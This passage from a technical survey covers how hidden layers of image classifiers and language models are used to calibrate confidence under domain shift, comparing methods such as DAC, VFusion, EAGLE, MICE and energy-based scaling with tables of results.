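| Sketches | 32.99 | 33.07 | 31.11 | 34.90 | 28.45 |

The features after the activation were best on seven of the 11 collections, including all five kinds of damage. Giving the probe four times as many features does not alone explain this result, because the features just before the activation are equally numerous but did only 0.1 percentage points better than the block output on speckle noise.

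The same point was the worst of the eight on CIFAR-10 and flowers, and its accuracy dropped sharply in the last blocks. This makes it a risky choice when the strength of the shift is unknown. Odonnat and colleagues recommend the normalised features as the safer option, but these beat the block output by at most 1.1 percentage points in the table.

Odonnat and colleagues also tested whether shift makes the last blocks worse. Earlier researchers had found that middle layers of language models often work better than the last one, and attributed this to training on next-token prediction. But this vision transformer was not trained that way, and its middle blocks still did better on data that differed strongly from its training data. When Odonnat and colleagues trained the whole network further on each new dataset, the last block became the best again. This is evidence that shift is a cause, and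 it means the best block may change whenever engineers retrain a network.

They trained their probes on labelled images from each new collection, including damaged ones, so the experiment measures how much class information about the new images is present at each point in the network. Someone correcting a network before the shift occurs has to train probes on clean images, and those probes may not find the same information in shifted images.

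### Choosing layers without labels

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) uses only unlabelled in-domain images to choose layers for detecting new classes. It mainly uses CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and using softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. If the highest probability is low, the photograph may belong to a new class.

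They compute this highest probability at several layers by passing the intermediate features through CLIP's existing final projection. They then average the results over a set of layers that always includes the last one. To choose the set, they calculate the average score of each in-domain image for every candidate set and sort the scores into bins. If p_b is the share of images in bin b, the entropy is

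$$H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

They select the set of layers whose scores have the lowest entropy. With four bins, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94, while equal shares give 1.39. This assumes that new images are easier to tell apart from familiar ones when the familiar ones have similar scores. But a score that is the same for every possible image has zero entropy and cannot detect anything. Low entropy is therefore only a rough guide, and its usefulness has to be tested.

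In most networks, the last layer was the best single layer. Averaging several layers often helped, and sets of three to six worked best. The table gives the average share, across several test sets, of new-class images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet images. RN50x4 is a ResNet version of CLIP, and the other three networks are vision transformers.

| CLIP network | Last layer | Selected layers |
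|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.61% | 29.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.27% | 30.70% |
| RN50x4 | 45.16% | 41.61% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.16% | 37.09% |

The ResNet gained 3.55 percentage points, while the largest transformer, ViT-L/14, gained almost nothing. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this partly to ViT-L/14's layers being more alike. The two smaller transformers gained the most, so the difference doesn't depend only on whether a model is a ResNet or a transformer. An average gain can also include losses on some datasets. With ViT-B/16, the selected layers lowered the error on textures from 57.34% to 25.51%, but raised it on SUN, a set of photographs of scenes, from 37.41% to 45.58%.

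The best sets of layers were similar within one in-domain dataset but differed between datasets, so a set that works for ImageNet may not suit another task. Random sets did about as well on average as sets chosen by the entropy rule, but their results varied much more. Most of the average gain may therefore come from using several layers, and the entropy rule may mainly reduce the risk of choosing a bad set.

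The type of training mattered too. When Meza De la Jara and colleagues combined the layers of vision transformers trained in the ordinary way, on labelled images, the results changed very little. DAC and LATES usually correct classifiers trained with labels, so the gains seen with CLIP may not carry over to these methods.

### Combining the features of every layer

A classifier could also take all the layers as input and learn what to use. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) first measured how much this could help. They attached a small nonlinear classifier to each of the 12 blocks of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They then counted the images that the last block's classifier got wrong but at least one earlier classifier got right.

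On ImageNet, the last classifier was wrong on 10,971 of 50,000 images, and all 12 classifiers were wrong on 9,007 of those, so a classifier on an earlier block was right for 18% of the last one's mistakes. Across 16 image collections, this share ranged from 18% to 76%. These figures are upper limits on the mistakes that earlier blocks could correct, since nobody knows in advance which block to trust for a given image. High shares are also easier to get with few classes. In a two-class task, any classifier that disagrees with a wrong answer is right.

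VFusion joins the class-token features of all 12 blocks into one vector of 9,216 numbers. A small network compresses this vector to 256 numbers, which a classifier uses to make the prediction. An extra penalty during training discourages redundancy among the 256 numbers. The table compares VFusion with simpler ways to combine the blocks. The five shifted tests cover corrupted images and changes in the make-up of the data.

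| Method | Accuracy, 16 ordinary tests | Accuracy, 5 shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single block | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Equal average of all blocks' probabilities | 88.4% | 78.4% |
| Learned weights for each block's predictions | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| VFusion | 91.4% | 84.6% |

Like LATES, the third method learns a fixed weight for each block and combines the blocks' class scores. It gained only 0.2 percentage points over the best single block on ordinary tests and 0.1 under shift. This adds to the doubts about LATES on vision transformers, though LATES could still improve their calibration without changing many predictions. Weighting all blocks equally did worse than using the best single block, especially under shift, so poor early blocks should not get the same weight as later ones.

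Di Salvo and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing blocks for VFusion on nine ordinary image collections. Accuracy was 85.6% with all 12 blocks, 85.3% with the last half and 84.7% with every second block. On aircraft models, which differ only in small details, the figures were 79.6%, 78.4% and 76.6%. For a method that classifies from the features, consecutive late blocks therefore worked better than evenly spaced ones, though the differences were usually small. The comparison used in-domain images, so the ranking might change under domain shift.

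VFusion's gains over the best single block were again smaller for networks trained with labels (up to about 1.7 points) than for CLIP (more than 6 points in one case).

### Accuracy and detection are different goals

Of the experiments on layer choice above, only those with DAC and LATES measured calibration. The others measured accuracy or detection of new classes, either of which can improve while calibration gets worse.

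Suppose a probe on the last layer is right on 60% of shifted images and has an average confidence of 0.65. A probe on an earlier layer is right on 64%, but its average confidence is 0.75. The earlier probe is more accurate, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 11 percentage points instead of 5. A correction fitted on clean data might close this gap or widen it.

Better detection of new classes does not mean better calibration either, because a score can rank images well even if its values do not match the network's accuracy. These studies can help engineers decide which layers to try, but engineers still have to measure the calibration of each choice.

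### A procedure for choosing layers

None of these studies tests a complete procedure for choosing layers under domain shift. Their results support working in this order:

1. Fit temperature scaling and a correction that uses one late layer. These are the baselines that a method with more layers has to beat. On text, Hashimoto and colleagues got a slightly lower ECE with distances at the final layer alone than with DAC at every layer.

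2. Choose a few layers that differ from each other. To measure distances in a residual network, start with the ends of its four groups, which Tomani and colleagues have tested. For probes on a vision transformer, try several consecutive late blocks first. Read the features at the block output or after the normalisation, unless there is strong evidence for another point.

3. Fit non-negative weights on the in-domain validation set, then repeat the fit on random halves of it. If weight moves from one layer to another while the validation score stays about the same, the data cannot distinguish these layers. For DAC, it is then safer to keep one of them or divide the weight between them than to trust a single fit. Adjust for differences in the scale of the distances before dividing the weight.

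4. Compare a small number of layer sets on labelled shifted data that will not be part of the final test. For photographs, the four extra corruption types from Hendrycks and Dietterich serve this purpose. A hospital could use scans from a second site. Use this data only to choose between sets and keep fitting the weights in-domain, since fitting on damaged images can sacrifice calibration on clean ones.

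5. Judge each set by its ECE together with the NLL or Brier score, on both clean and shifted data. If the larger set does not clearly improve on the baselines, use the simpler correction.

6. Test the chosen method once on a different kind of shift. A set of layers selected for its performance under blur may do badly with a new scanner, and data used to select the layers cannot reveal this.

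## Confidence from the hidden layers of language models

An image classifier makes one choice from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text by choosing one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so its confidence can refer to different things.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that token serves as its confidence. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of the tokens, so three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73. But this makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long, and the probability of a right answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". One can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. This judgment can be right even when the answer is wrong, as when a model writes a faulty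 program and then answers "No" when asked whether it works.

Domain shift is also different for language models, whose inputs may come from a school subject, programming language or software tool that was missing from the data used to fit the correction.

### From a hidden state to vocabulary scores

For each token, a language model keeps a vector to which every transformer block adds its output. After the last block, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits. Because the vector has the same length after every block, one can apply the same two operations earlier:

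$$\text{logits}_l=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)$$

Here h_l is the hidden state, the vector after block l. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each. Researchers call this projection the logit lens.

The logit lens needs no training, whereas a probe learns its own weights for each layer. However, the projection that the lens uses was trained only on the output of the last block, so the scores from early blocks can be meaningless even if those blocks contain information that a probe could find.

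### Calibration from layer to layer

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to measure how accuracy and calibration change from layer to layer in four models: Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their main test was MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. At every layer, they projected the hidden state of the last prompt token and computed the accuracy, the ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

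In Phi-2, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% through the early layers, began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. The expected calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell towards the last layer, 31, while accuracy barely changed. So the last few layers mostly corrected the confidence of answers that earlier layers had already produced. The other three models showed a similar late phase, though its length and sharpness varied. Stopping a model early to save computation may therefore give accurate answers with badly calibrated confidence.

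The pattern was clear only on MMLU. On four other datasets, including tests of grammar and film-review sentiment, accuracy kept improving through the layers, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate a change in calibration from a change in accuracy. They note that earlier work on image networks found the best calibration in the middle layers. That work used trained probes, so either the type of network or the method used to read the layers could explain the difference.

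Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls confidence. If A_i is the hidden state after layer i, they averaged the directions of the last three changes:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i-A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i-A_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of ĉ to the hidden states of Phi-2 lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the same procedure gave no consistent improvement in Mistral or the Llama models. The Phi-2 results were also compared with the unchanged model, which doesn't show whether ordinary temperature scaling would have lowered the ECE as much.

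### Averaging the layers when a model rates its answer

EAGLE, which Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, applies the logit lens to a model's rating of its own answer. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks for a score from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct). EAGLE projects the hidden states of the last k layers at the point where the model is about to write the score. It averages the resulting logits, applies softmax to the ten digits alone, and computes the expected score:

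$$C=\sum_{s=0}^{9}s\,p_s$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that only the scores 9, 5 and 0 are possible. The last layer gives them the logits 4, 1 and 0, and an earlier layer gives 0, 1 and 0. The last layer's logits give an expected score of 8.7, which is divided by 9 to get a confidence of 0.96. Averaging the two layers gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, which lower the expected score to 7.2 and the confidence to 0.80. The most probable score is 9 in both cases, so a method that uses only the written score would give the same confidence for both.

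Xiao and colleagues tested EAGLE on MMLU, trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They compared it with four other methods, based on the agreement between several sampled answers, the variety of those answers' meanings, the probability that the model labels its answer true, and a weighted probability of the answer's tokens. The table compares EAGLE with the best of these four methods on each measure, in percentages averaged over the three datasets.

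| Model | ECE, best other method | ECE, EAGLE | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 12.6 | 3.2 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 70B | 9.0 | 3.1 | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 14.0 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4 | 6.2 | 57.8 | 64.8 |

The ECE improved far more than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. For Llama3 8B on MMLU, EAGLE had an ECE of 0.4% but an AUROC of 55.1%, close to chance. Its average confidence was about right, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much like giving every prediction the same confidence.

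An ablation separates the effect of the layers from that of the expected score. The values are ECE in percent.

| Layers | Score | Llama3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Most probable | 27.9 | 25.4 | 31.6 | 9.8 |
| Last | Expected | 18.8 | 22.7 | 30.5 | 8.5 |
| Several | Most probable | 28.3 | 25.4 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
| Several | Expected | 1.7 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 3.0 |

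Using several layers helped only in combination with the expected score. This may be because earlier layers have flatter logits, so averaging them in lowers an overconfident score as a higher temperature would. The obvious test would be to apply a temperature to the last layer's logits, but the ablation doesn't include this.

EAGLE trains no weights, but Xiao and colleagues tuned its settings on questions from the same datasets they tested on, and they did not test it under domain shift. One reason for caution is that the ECE of Llama3 8B on TriviaQA rose from 1.7% to 13.6% when they changed the prompt so that the model had to explain its rating first.

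### Comparing early drafts of a tool call

A wrong answer to a trivia question misinforms someone, but a wrong command can delete their files. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, estimate how likely a model's tool call is to be correct before a program executes it. Their method, MICE, has four steps:

1. The language model writes a tool call.
2. At every earlier layer, the logit lens gives the highest-scoring token for each position in the call. Together these tokens form a draft.
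3. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call.
4. A small classifier takes these similarities and the probability of the final call, and predicts whether the call is correct.

Subramani and colleagues expected tool calls that take shape gradually to be more reliable than those that change drastically in the last few layers. For Llama3-8B, the outputs decoded from roughly the first two thirds of the layers looked random, and later ones increasingly resembled the final call. LogitDynamics applies a similar idea to the leading classes of an image classifier.

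To measure usefulness as well as calibration, they gave a correct call a value of 1, no call a value of 0 and a wrong call a penalty. At a confidence of 0.8, executing the call has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if the penalty is 1, and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 if the penalty is 9, in which case it is better not to act. A call is worth executing above a confidence of 0.5 when the penalty is 1, and above 0.9 when it is 9. The next table shows utility averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

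The experiments used 50 tools, 1,500 training examples and 750 test examples. The baseline recalibrates the probability of the tool call with a smooth curve fitted to the same training examples. The MICE results here use a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. The calibration error is a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth curve.

| Model | Measure | Recalibrated probability | MICE | MICE, unseen tools |
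|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Calibration error | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Llama3-8B | Average utility | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Average utility | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Calibration error | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Average utility | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

On familiar tools, the hidden layers improved decisions but not calibration. The last column shows a test under shift, in which Subramani and colleagues left each tool out of the training data in turn. MICE then lost its advantage in utility and was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, though the comparison favored the baseline, which had seen examples of every tool. A simpler version of MICE that uses logistic regression had about the same calibration error on unseen tools as on familiar ones, but it had gained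 less from the hidden layers to begin with. It did about as well with only the probability of the call as with all the drafts.

### Neighbours and their labels in text classification

The methods so far read the vocabulary scores of a model that generates text. For models that sort text into classes, Hashimoto and colleagues, who also applied DAC to all layers, use the distances and labels of an input's neighbours at the last layer. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies the logits by

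$$W=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-d_k/\tau}+\lambda\left(\frac{S}{K}+b\right)$$

where d_k is the distance to the k-th of K neighbours and S is the number of neighbours in the predicted class. An optimiser fits α, τ, λ and b on the validation set. Multiplying by W is the same as using a temperature of 1/W.

Suppose α and λ are 0.5, τ is 1, b is 0.1, and a film review has three neighbours, each at a distance of 1. If all three have the predicted label, W is 0.73. If only one does, W is 0.40. For logits of 3 and 0, the confidence is 0.90 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

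Labels help less when the task concerns single words. To recognize names, Hashimoto and colleagues classify every token and multiply the confidences of the tokens in each name. Under shift, kNN-UE's ECE was only slightly lower than DAC's, at 7.5% versus 7.9% on newspaper articles and 14.2% versus 14.4% on telephone conversations. An ECE of 14% is still far too high to use the confidence as a probability.

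Searching for the neighbours of every token also doubled the processing time for one test set of broadcast news, from 2.5 to 5.0 seconds, while DAC on all layers took 183 seconds. Compressing the stored vectors cut the time for kNN-UE to 3.3 seconds and raised its ECE only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Adding two more shortcuts reduced the time to 2.9 seconds, but the search then found almost none of the true neighbours, and the ECE on newspaper articles rose from 7.5% to 8.1%.

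### Whether to trust a model's verdict on its own code

The most detailed test of hidden states under shift concerns computer programs. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had each of two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs per problem. The model then received the problem with one of its own programs and gave a one-token verdict, Yes or No, on whether the program was correct. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests that come with the problem.

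The verdicts were poor. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, was between 57% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. On one set of problems, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its programs, though only 40% passed the tests. Running tests or letting the model reason at length is more reliable but slower, so a quick way to tell which verdicts to trust would be useful.

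Campos and colleagues tested the predictors under two kinds of shift. For the benchmark shift, they trained on either LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench and tested on the other. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles from programming contests, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. For the language shift, they used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, training on one language and testing on another. No problem appeared in both training and testing.

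They compared six predictors, none of which runs the program:

- Output confidence is the probability of the verdict, or of "Yes" when the aim is to predict whether the program is correct.
- The probe is a linear classifier on the whole hidden state at one layer, read where the model is about to give its verdict.
- LAT compares passing and failing programs for the same problem and finds the main direction in which their hidden states differ. A program's score is its position along this direction.
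- EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several programs for one problem are spread. It needs no labels and gives one score per problem.
- Counterfactual simulation copies part of a program's hidden state into runs on other programs and measures how often the verdict carries over.
- The value probe is a linear classifier on that same part of the hidden state.

#### The causal subspace

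Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) introduce counterfactual simulation and the value probe in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. An ordinary probe may rely on any feature that accompanies correct answers in the training data, including features the model does not use. Huang and colleagues look for the part of the hidden state that determines the model's answer and expect it to stay informative when irrelevant details change. In one task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two limits, and the shift replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUROC under shift by 13.84% over earlier methods.

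For code, Campos and colleagues find this part of the hidden state as follows:

1. They choose two programs that the model judged correctly. One is the base and the other the source.
2. They run the model on both and record the hidden states h(b) and h(s) at one layer.
3. They replace part of the base's hidden state with the corresponding part of the source's:

$$h'=h(b)+RR^{\top}\bigl(h(s)-h(b)\bigr)$$

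4. They continue the base run from h′ and check whether the model now gives the source's verdict.

The matrix R has six columns, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, which define a six-dimensional subspace. Training adjusts R over many pairs until the replacement transfers the verdict as reliably as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the hidden state had only two numbers and the subspace covered only the first, a base of (2, 5) and a source of (−3, 1) would give h′ = (−3, 5). If the verdict then switches to the source's, the first number controls the verdict.

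The value probe predicts the verdict on a new program from the six numbers Rᵀh. It is again trained only on correctly judged programs. If p is the predicted probability of "Yes", the score is |p − ½|. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 both give 0.45, a sign of a clear verdict, while 0.6 gives 0.1. The method therefore assumes that wrong verdicts tend to be unclear. If the model is firmly wrong about a program, its verdict still gets a high score.

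#### Results for verdicts

The table gives the AUROC for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, averaged over three splits of the problems. LCB stands for LiveCodeBench and BCB for BigCodeBench, and an arrow points from the training benchmark to the test benchmark.

| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
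| Qwen, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Qwen, counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| Qwen, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss, output confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.556 |
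| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat output confidence by 0.11 in the same language and by 0.09 in a new one. The ordinary probe did just as well in the same language but lost most of its lead in the new one. Across the six language pairs, the value probe beat the best method without a causal subspace by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063).

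For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best other predictor in a new language. Counterfactual simulation had the highest average, but its results varied widely across the three divisions of the problems.

Changing the benchmark was harder still. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained predictors scored below 0.5 when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, so they ranked wrong verdicts above correct ones slightly more often than the reverse. In the other direction, the causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly above output confidence at 0.67. BigCodeBench itself is part of the difficulty, since even predictors trained on it never exceeded 0.64.

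#### What the ranking captures

All these results measure ranking, not calibration. For example, output confidence had nearly the same AUROC across languages, but its calibration could still have become much worse.

The AUROC also compares programs from different problems, so it mixes the ability to recognise problems the model judges badly with the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem. Suppose a model judges every program correctly on an easy problem and nearly every program wrongly on a hard one. A predictor that only recognises the hard problem will get a high AUROC, even though it gives every program for that problem the same score. Campos and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC by comparing only programs for the same problem. In a new language, this lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts to about 0.62 for the probe and both causal methods.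 The advantage of the causal subspace therefore came mainly from identifying problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable.

The gain came from the subspace's learned directions, not its small size. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the learned subspace reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe on the whole hidden state and 0.48 to 0.61 for random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer. Counterfactual simulation, which copies hidden states between runs, did no better than the value probe. It also needs 16 extra runs per program, while the value probe needs none once the subspace has been learned.

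However, a subspace that controlled the verdict did not always yield a useful predictor. At layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, replacing the subspace transferred the verdict in more than 90% of cases, but the value probe's AUROC in a new language was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, the verdict transferred in only 54% to 64% of cases, but the AUROC was higher, at 0.56 to 0.68. This may be because a subspace can encode which verdict the model will give without encoding whether that verdict is right.

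#### Results for programs

The causal methods lost their advantage when predicting whether the program itself is correct. In a new language, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.81 for both causal methods, 0.80 for LAT, 0.79 for the probe and 0.76 for output confidence. For gpt-oss, no trained predictor was significantly better than output confidence, which scored 0.69. Predictions of program correctness carried over between benchmarks fairly well, unlike predictions about verdicts, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82 for Qwen3-Coder from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench.

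Much of this success again came from recognising hard problems. A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before the model had written any code reached 0.891 in the same language, while one that read it during the verdict reached 0.886. Among programs for the same problem, no method exceeded 0.64 in a new language. These predictors can help decide which problems need testing, but they are little help in picking the best of ten programs.

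EigenScore gave no consistent benefit. It scored only 0.53 at predicting which language-shift problems Qwen3-Coder would mostly solve, compared with 0.78 for output confidence. Because EigenScore requires no training, it cannot lose accuracy under shift through outdated training, but this helps little when it starts near chance.

### Sets of answers instead of a single confidence

A model can also signal uncertainty by returning several answers. Conformal prediction chooses how many to return so that the set contains a correct answer with at least a given probability, such as 90%. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden layers to decide which answers enter the set.

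The procedure needs a score F between 0 and 1 for each candidate answer. For every question in a calibration set, it samples several answers and records 1 − F for the correct answer with the highest score, or infinity if none is correct. It then sorts the recorded values in ascending order and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where N is the number of calibration questions and α is the allowed error rate. For a new question, the prediction set contains every sampled answer whose 1 − F is no higher than the threshold.

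Suppose nine calibration questions give the values 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70, and α is 0.2. The threshold is the eighth value, 0.50, so the set for a new question contains all answers with a score of at least 0.5. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. It holds for any score, but a better score makes the sets smaller.

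Wang and colleagues base their score on how much the question raises the probability of a response at each layer. They apply the logit lens twice, with and without the question x in the prompt. For a response with tokens y₁, …, y_T, the information at layer l is

$$I_l=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p_l(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p_l(y_t\mid y_{<t})\bigr]$$

If a one-token response has a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.01 without it, I_l is 3.9. The method adds these values over all layers, then rescales the totals so that the lowest among the responses to a question becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It averages the rescaled totals over all responses that give the same answer. The final score is the mean of this average and the share of responses that give the answer. An answer with an average of 0.8 that appears in 12 of 20 responses scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

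Because of the rescaling, the hidden-layer half can rank the responses to one question but largely loses their overall level. The best response gets a 1 even if the question adds little information to any of them. The code predictors did almost the opposite, as they mainly recognised hard problems.

Wang and colleagues tested the method under domain shift on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They calibrated on one subject, such as law, and tested on another, such as physics. They compared the method with SConU-Pro, which relies on the model's outputs. Averaged over five language models, the method's answer sets missed the correct answer on 11.9% of questions, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, and contained 1.80 answers on average, compared with 2.17. The method did better on both measures for all five models.

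The sets thus contained a correct answer for about 88% of questions from other subjects. Wang and colleagues do not state the target error rate for these averages, so it is unclear whether the method met it. The 11.9% error rate would miss a target of 10% but meet one of 20%. When calibration and test questions came from the same subjects, the error rates were 8.7% for a target of 10% and 16.9% for a target of 20%. Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee under shift. They also did not test a version of the score that uses only the last layer, so the gain may come from comparing prompts with and without the question rather than from using earlier layers.

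## Comparisons with logit-only methods and tests on real-world shifts

DAC lowered the ECE on nearly every corruption benchmark Tomani and colleagues tried, but most of the logit-only corrections in those tests were simple. Newer methods use only the logits to set a separate temperature for each input. If they do as well as DAC, there is little reason to store training features and search for neighbours. The result may also depend on the type of shift tested, because a method that works on blur and noise may fail on images from a new scanner.

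### Setting the temperature from the size of the logits

Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon introduced, uses the free energy of an input's logits:

$$\mathcal F(z)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Free energy is the energy score with its sign reversed, so large logits give a low free energy. Kim and Kwon expect it to separate right predictions from wrong ones because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, especially those with a high probability. Inputs that resemble well-learned training examples should therefore have one large logit and a low free energy. On CIFAR-10-C, energy scores fell along with accuracy as the image corruption got worse.

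The method has four steps:

1. Engineers fit an ordinary temperature T₀ on the clean validation images.
2. They compute the free energy of each validation image and of a small set of unrelated images, such as textures, that show none of the classes.
3. They fit one Gaussian curve, P_right, to the free energies of correctly classified images, and another, P_wrong, to those of misclassified and unrelated images.
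4. They set each input's temperature to

$$T(z)=T_0-\theta_1P_{\text{right}}(\mathcal F(z))+\theta_2P_{\text{wrong}}(\mathcal F(z))$$

and choose θ₁ and θ₂ to minimise the squared error between the probabilities and their targets. For unrelated images, the target is zero for every class. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the closest they can get to this target is an equal share for each class.

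Suppose T₀ is 1.5, θ₁ is 2 and θ₂ is 4. Correct predictions have an average energy score of 10 and incorrect ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 2. The logits (10, 8) and (3, 1) have energy scores of 10.13 and 3.13. Ordinary temperature scaling gives both pairs a confidence of 0.79. Energy-based scaling gives the first pair a temperature of 1.10 and a confidence of 0.86, and the second a temperature of 2.30 and a confidence of 0.71.

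For the logits (30, 28), both curves are nearly zero, so the temperature returns to 1.5. The method therefore adapts only to inputs whose energy is within the range of the fitting data. It does not stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 as inputs move far from the training data.

Kim and Kwon compared energy-based scaling with six other logit-only corrections on ten combinations of network and dataset, averaging the ECE over clean and corrupted images. It had the lowest mean ECE in all ten. But it had the advantage of using unrelated images (100 for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 for ImageNet), while the other corrections used none, so Kim and Kwon also ran it without them. The table gives the ECE in percent.

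| Data and network | Temperature scaling | Energy-based, no unrelated images | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-201 | 9.30 | 5.44 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-201 | 11.21 | 6.91 | 5.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 12.54 | 10.45 | 7.35 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 4.92 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.31 |

The energy formula helped by itself on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet the whole gain came from the unrelated images. It made little difference whether these showed textures or house numbers.

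The gains were larger on images without artificial corruption. For the ImageNet DenseNet-201, the ECE fell from 24.35% with temperature scaling to 15.22% on ImageNet-R, from 33.77% to 24.81% on ImageNet-A, and from 25.62% to 17.13% on ImageNet-Sketch. These errors are still far too high to use the confidence as a probability.

### Energy-based scaling with and without DAC

Kim and Kwon also combined energy-based scaling with DAC. The table gives the ECE in percent. SPL is the correction that fits a smooth curve to the confidence of the predicted class.

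| Test set and network | ETS | ETS with DAC | SPL | SPL with DAC | Energy-based | Energy-based with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, VGG-19 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 15.12 | 8.45 | 5.98 | 7.81 |
| CIFAR-100-C, VGG-19 | 22.21 | 11.97 | 27.97 | 12.28 | 11.92 | 8.99 |
| ImageNet-C, DenseNet-201 | 7.34 | 5.07 | 8.05 | 5.96 | 4.96 | 5.72 |

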